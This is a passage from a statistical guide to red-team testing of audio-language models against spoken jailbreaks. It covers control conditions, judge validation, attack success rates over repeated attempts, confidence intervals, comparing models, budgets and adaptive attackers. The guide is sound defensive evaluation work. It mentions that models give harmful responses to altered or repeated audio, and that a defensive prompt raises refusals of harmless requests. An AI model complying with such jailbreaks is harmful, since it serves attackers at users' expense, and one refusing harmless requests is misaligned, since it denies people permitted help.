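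*RedVox* (2026) supports including a third version, text with a silent recording. On open models, written requests got more harmful responses when the researchers attached silence or noise, by up to 20% for Voxtral. A tester who compared only speech and text might attribute to the voice an effect that any audio file would have produced.

In a test of altered audio, the unaltered recordings also need as many attempts as the altered ones.

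Harmless requests are necessary because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* used 100 harmless requests alongside its 100 harmful ones. A defensive system prompt lowered the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%, so the attack success rate alone would make the prompt look much better than it is.

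Harmless requests in each voice can also reveal voices the model doesn't understand. For harmful requests, the tester can check understanding separately. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of assistants for wearable devices, asks models to describe the user's intent and the possible harm, without asking whether they would help. The tester could ask a similar question about a sample of recordings, in a separate conversation so that it doesn't affect the jailbreak attempt.

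### Step 5: Validate the judge

Human reviewers should label a sample of flagged and unflagged responses for each model and each type of input, without knowing which condition a response came from. If they read 300 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no successes, then probably fewer than 1% of all unflagged responses are successes the judge missed. With 13,000 unflagged responses, that could still mean more than 100 missed successes.

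The choice of judge can add more uncertainty than random sampling does. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three model judges score 141 responses that four commercial models gave to safety benchmark prompts. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements specific to particular responses added 16.7%. Messing estimates that moving from one judge and one prompt wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing further to five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

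Those repetitions were new calls on stored responses, so the result doesn't mean repeated attempts on the tested model are wasteful. Averaging three judges makes the score depend less on which one the tester chose, but it doesn't replace the human labels.

### Step 6: Report the rates and the spread between requests

ASR@1 is the share of all attempts that succeed, provided each request has the same number of attempts. Estimating ASR@K requires more care, because the stored-attempts formula given earlier assumes that the attempts on each request are independent, and attempts that use the same recording are not.

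Suppose a tester makes ten recordings of a request and sends each one five times. One recording succeeds every time and the others never do. An attacker who tries five different recordings has a 50% chance of including the one that works. An attacker who picks one recording and sends it five times has a 10% chance. Choosing five of the 50 stored attempts at random gives a 42% chance of at least one success, which matches neither attacker. To estimate the success rate for an attacker who uses a new recording for each of *K* attempts, the tester should select *K* different recordings at random, take one attempt from each, and average over many selections. For an attacker who repeats one recording, the tester should select all *K* attempts from the same recording.

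The difference could be large across a whole test. If success probabilities in the invented example follow Beta distributions, ten attempts would succeed at least once on 54% of requests with ten different recordings, but on 43% with a single recording. Both attackers have an ASR@1 of 15%. If every attempt on every request had exactly a 15% chance of success, both would succeed at least once on 80% of requests.

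A report should therefore show how *p* varies between requests. A plain histogram of observed rates exaggerates the variation, because a request with *p* = 5% has a 60% chance of no successes in ten attempts, which would make it look completely safe. Fitting a Beta distribution to the success counts, as Feng and colleagues do in SABER, avoids this. In their simulation with 159 requests, ten attempts per request gave much better estimates than five, and 50 were almost as good as 1,000. Because SABER assumes independent attempts, an audio tester who applies it should use a new recording for each attempt.

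#### Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results

The usual approximate interval is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails when successes are rare. After no successes in 100 attempts, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. After two successes, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates.

A Wilson interval avoids these problems. It includes each value of *p* for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that this value of *p* implies. For an observed rate *r* in *N* trials, with *z* = 1.96, its ends are

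$$\frac{r+\frac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}$$

The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 0 to 3.7% with no successes in 100 trials, and 0.6% to 7.0% with two. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1.

A Wilson interval assumes that trials are independent. It suits repeated attempts with one recording, or a test in which each request contributes a single yes or no, such as whether any of ten attempts succeeded. Larsen uses it this way for the share of 876 requests with mixed verdicts. It doesn't suit 1,590 attempts spread over 159 requests, because attempts at the same request aren't independent.

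#### Why pooled attempts give intervals that are too narrow

If ten attempts on a request always ended the same way, they would contain no more information about other requests than one attempt. Treating them as ten independent results would make the interval about a third of its proper width. Real attempts on the same request vary more, so the interval would be too narrow by a smaller amount. In the invented example, treating 1,590 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points, while the correct figure is 1.9 with one recording per request and 1.6 with ten.

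Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by running 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the problems. Pooled intervals were typically about half as wide as they should have been for generalizing to new problems. The same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary for estimating the average on those 99 problems alone, because that average doesn't depend on how much new problems might differ.

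The tests used a temperature of 0.3 and didn't involve jailbreaks, so the factor of two may not apply here. But Miller found the same problem in a reading test with several questions per passage, where standard errors tripled once he accounted for the grouping.

#### Resampling whole requests

A cluster bootstrap gives an interval for almost any statistic, including ASR@K:

1. Draw 159 requests at random from the 159 in the test, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
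2. Keep all the attempts that belong to each chosen request.
3. Recalculate the success rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of a question aren't independent. Recordings of one request are much like those paraphrases.

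Some researchers also resample the attempts within each request, but this can distort ASR@K when *K* equals the number of stored attempts. If a request has one success in 100 attempts, a random sample of 100 drawn with replacement will miss that success 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report an ASR@100 of 67% with an interval from 51% to 70%, and describe the lower end as conservative. Missed successes probably make the interval lopsided. Storing more than *K* attempts per request reduces the problem.

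If a voice affects the success rate across all requests, resampling only the requests misses that effect. With ten or more voices, the tester can resample voices as well. With only two, no method can reliably estimate how much results would differ with other voices, so it's better to report each voice's results separately and limit the claim to those two voices.

A regression model with separate terms for requests, voices and recordings is an alternative to resampling, but it relies on more assumptions. Keller and colleagues use this type of model to separate sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question is. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that the usual version assumes all groups are equally varied, which may be wrong, and suggests comparing its results with those of a method that doesn't make this assumption.

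### Comparing two models

To compare two models, the tester should give both the same requests and the same audio files. The tester then subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each request and calculates the standard error of the average difference from how much those differences vary. If the same requests tend to succeed on both models, the subtraction cancels out that shared variation.

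Repeated attempts become more valuable in a paired comparison, where two models are compared question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 coding questions. With one answer per question and the pairing ignored, the gap between two models had to reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging several answers per question lowered this to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

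This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%. But they were estimating one model's score on new problems, where most of the variation comes from differences between problems. A paired comparison cancels much of that variation, so chance in the individual answers accounts for a larger share of what remains.

The same thing happens in the invented audio example. Suppose two models each have a success rate near 15%, and the correlation between their success probabilities across requests is 0.7. The table shows how many requests each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points:

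| | One attempt per request | Ten recordings per request, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests for each model | 801 | 250 |
| Same requests for both models | 669 | 118 |

Pairing reduces the number of requests needed only slightly with single attempts, but by more than half with ten recordings. The ten-recording design still uses more calls, 1,180 per model instead of 669, so it makes sense when good requests are scarce, as they often are.

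Comparing more models or voices makes a false positive more likely. Five voices form ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The tester should name the main comparison in advance and correct for the others. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such corrections, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

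### How many attempts do other aims need?

Estimating an average is only one reason to repeat attempts. For a single recording under fixed conditions:

| Aim | Attempts |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing a success when *p* = 10% | 29 |
| 95% chance of seeing a success when *p* = 1% | 299 |
| 95% chance of seeing a success when *p* = 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Estimate a *p* near 50% to within 10 points | About 96 |
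| Estimate a *p* near 50% to within 5 points | About 385 |

The first three rows also show how many refusals in a row it takes to put a given 95% upper limit on *p*. The limit is 1% after 299 refusals and about 3% after 100. A common shortcut approximates it by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. The 3% limit is lower than the 3.7% from the Wilson interval partly because it puts all of the allowed error on one side.

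The number of trials needed to check a repair depends on how often the jailbreak worked before. If it worked 30% of the time, nine refusals in a row would be good evidence of a change, since an unrepaired model would produce them only 4% of the time. If it worked 2% of the time, like the median successful recording in the Best-of-N resampling test, the tester would need 149 refusals in a row.

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests and the model refuses every time. If all requests had the same success probability *p*, the upper limit on *p* would be about 0.3%. But requests may differ, and up to 3% of similar requests could succeed every time even though none of them was among the 100 tested. The average success rate could then be as high as 3%, and a thousand more attempts on the same requests wouldn't rule that out.

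### A small version and a full version

A team that wants a usable estimate in a day can use the small version of the protocol. The full version is for a published comparison or a release decision.

| | Small | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 159 |
| Voices | 5 | 10 |
| Recordings per request in each voice | 1 | 2 |
| Attempts per recording | 2 | 5 |
| **Calls for spoken harmful requests** | 1,000 | 15,900 |
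| Calls for the same requests as text | 1,000 | 15,900 |
| Calls for text with silent audio | 200 | 1,590 |
| Calls for 100 harmless requests, once in each voice | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Total without an attack** | 2,700 | 34,390 |
| Extra calls for each audio attack | 1,000 | 15,900 |

The unaltered spoken requests are the control for any attack that alters the audio. With the invented values, including the one for the voice effect, the standard error of ASR@1 is about 2.9 points for the small version and 2.0 for the full one. If the true rate were 15%, the interval would be roughly 9% to 21% for the small version and 11% to 19% for the full one.

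The small version can estimate ASR@5 for an attacker who changes voice on every attempt, but it has only two attempts with each recording. The full version can estimate ASR@10 with a new voice each time and ASR@5 for a repeated recording. Its two recordings per voice also show whether a voice has a consistent effect on a request or the results vary from one recording to the next.

The published results should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculations:

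| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| Definition of success, choice of requests and attack conditions | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Whether the rate covers only the tested requests or similar ones too | Keller and colleagues |
| Whether it covers only the tested voices | Extension to audio |
| Model version, dates, decoding settings and filters | Follows from the definition of *p* |
| Numbers of requests, voices, recordings and attempts | Follows from the variance formula |
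| Stopping rule, and any missing or repeated calls | Nguyen and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| ASR@1 and ASR@K, with what changed between attempts | Nguyen and colleagues, extended to recordings |
| Variation between requests and between attempts | Zhou and colleagues |
| Variation between recordings, and the rate for each voice | Extension to audio |
| Intervals that keep attempts on a request together | Miller |
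| Results for text, silent audio and harmless requests | *RedVox*; *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* |
| Judge error rates for each model and attack | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Verdict on every attempt, with the audio files available to other testers | Follows from the need to repeat exact recordings |

### Is this too expensive?

At 3.0 seconds per attempt, including the judge, the small version with one attack would take about three hours and the full version about 42 hours if the calls ran one after another. Those timings come from open models on particular hardware, and commercial services may be slower or limit the number of calls. The full version with an attack uses about 50,000 calls, compared with a maximum of more than a million for one model in the Best-of-N audio test.

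Human review may cost more than the calls. If 15% of attempts succeed, reviewers would have to read nearly 2,400 responses from the full version's spoken requests alone. When successes are this common, a random sample of a few hundred should be enough to estimate how many are real.

A team that can't afford even the small version should keep the number of requests high and cut the text and silent-audio controls first. Without those controls, it couldn't tell whether speech caused the successes, but it could still estimate how often they occur. Using only one voice would also save money, but the result may not hold for other speakers.

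### What if the company changes the model?

A success rate for a commercial model applies to the version that was available during the test. Testers can make it less likely that the model changes partway through by specifying a fixed version, where the service offers one, and finishing within a few days. They can also check for changes by comparing two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does.

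For example, a tester could make ten attempts with one recording of each of 100 requests at the start, then repeat them at the end, which adds 2,000 calls. Because both rounds use the same requests and recordings, variation among these cancels out, leaving only chance variation between attempts. With the invented *C*, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, so a shift of more than about 2.4 points would be unlikely if the model had not changed.

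This check would miss a small change or one that affects only a few requests. It could also mislead if the service returns stored responses, which Zhou and colleagues list as a threat to their own results. Counting distinct responses would help detect this. When a company releases a new version, the old rates still have some use, but the new version needs its own test. Running the same audio files on both versions allows a paired comparison.

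### What if attackers adapt?

After a refusal, real attackers change the wording, switch voices and copy whatever has worked for others. A success rate measured with fixed recordings can therefore be far below what a skilled attacker would achieve, no matter how many times each recording is tried.

A tester can account for attackers who adapt by treating a whole search as one trial. For each search, the attacker, whether a person or a program, gets a fixed number of calls to use in any way on one request. The trial succeeds if any response is harmful. Repeating the search from a fresh start shows how much its success depends on luck, and the variance formula still works if *m* counts searches instead of single attempts. A 30-call search, run five times on each of 100 requests, would take up to 15,000 calls.

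Another option is to let attackers develop their method on one set of requests, then test it unchanged on new ones. This gives a fair success rate for that method, but no number of repeated trials can put an upper limit on how often a better, untried attack might succeed.
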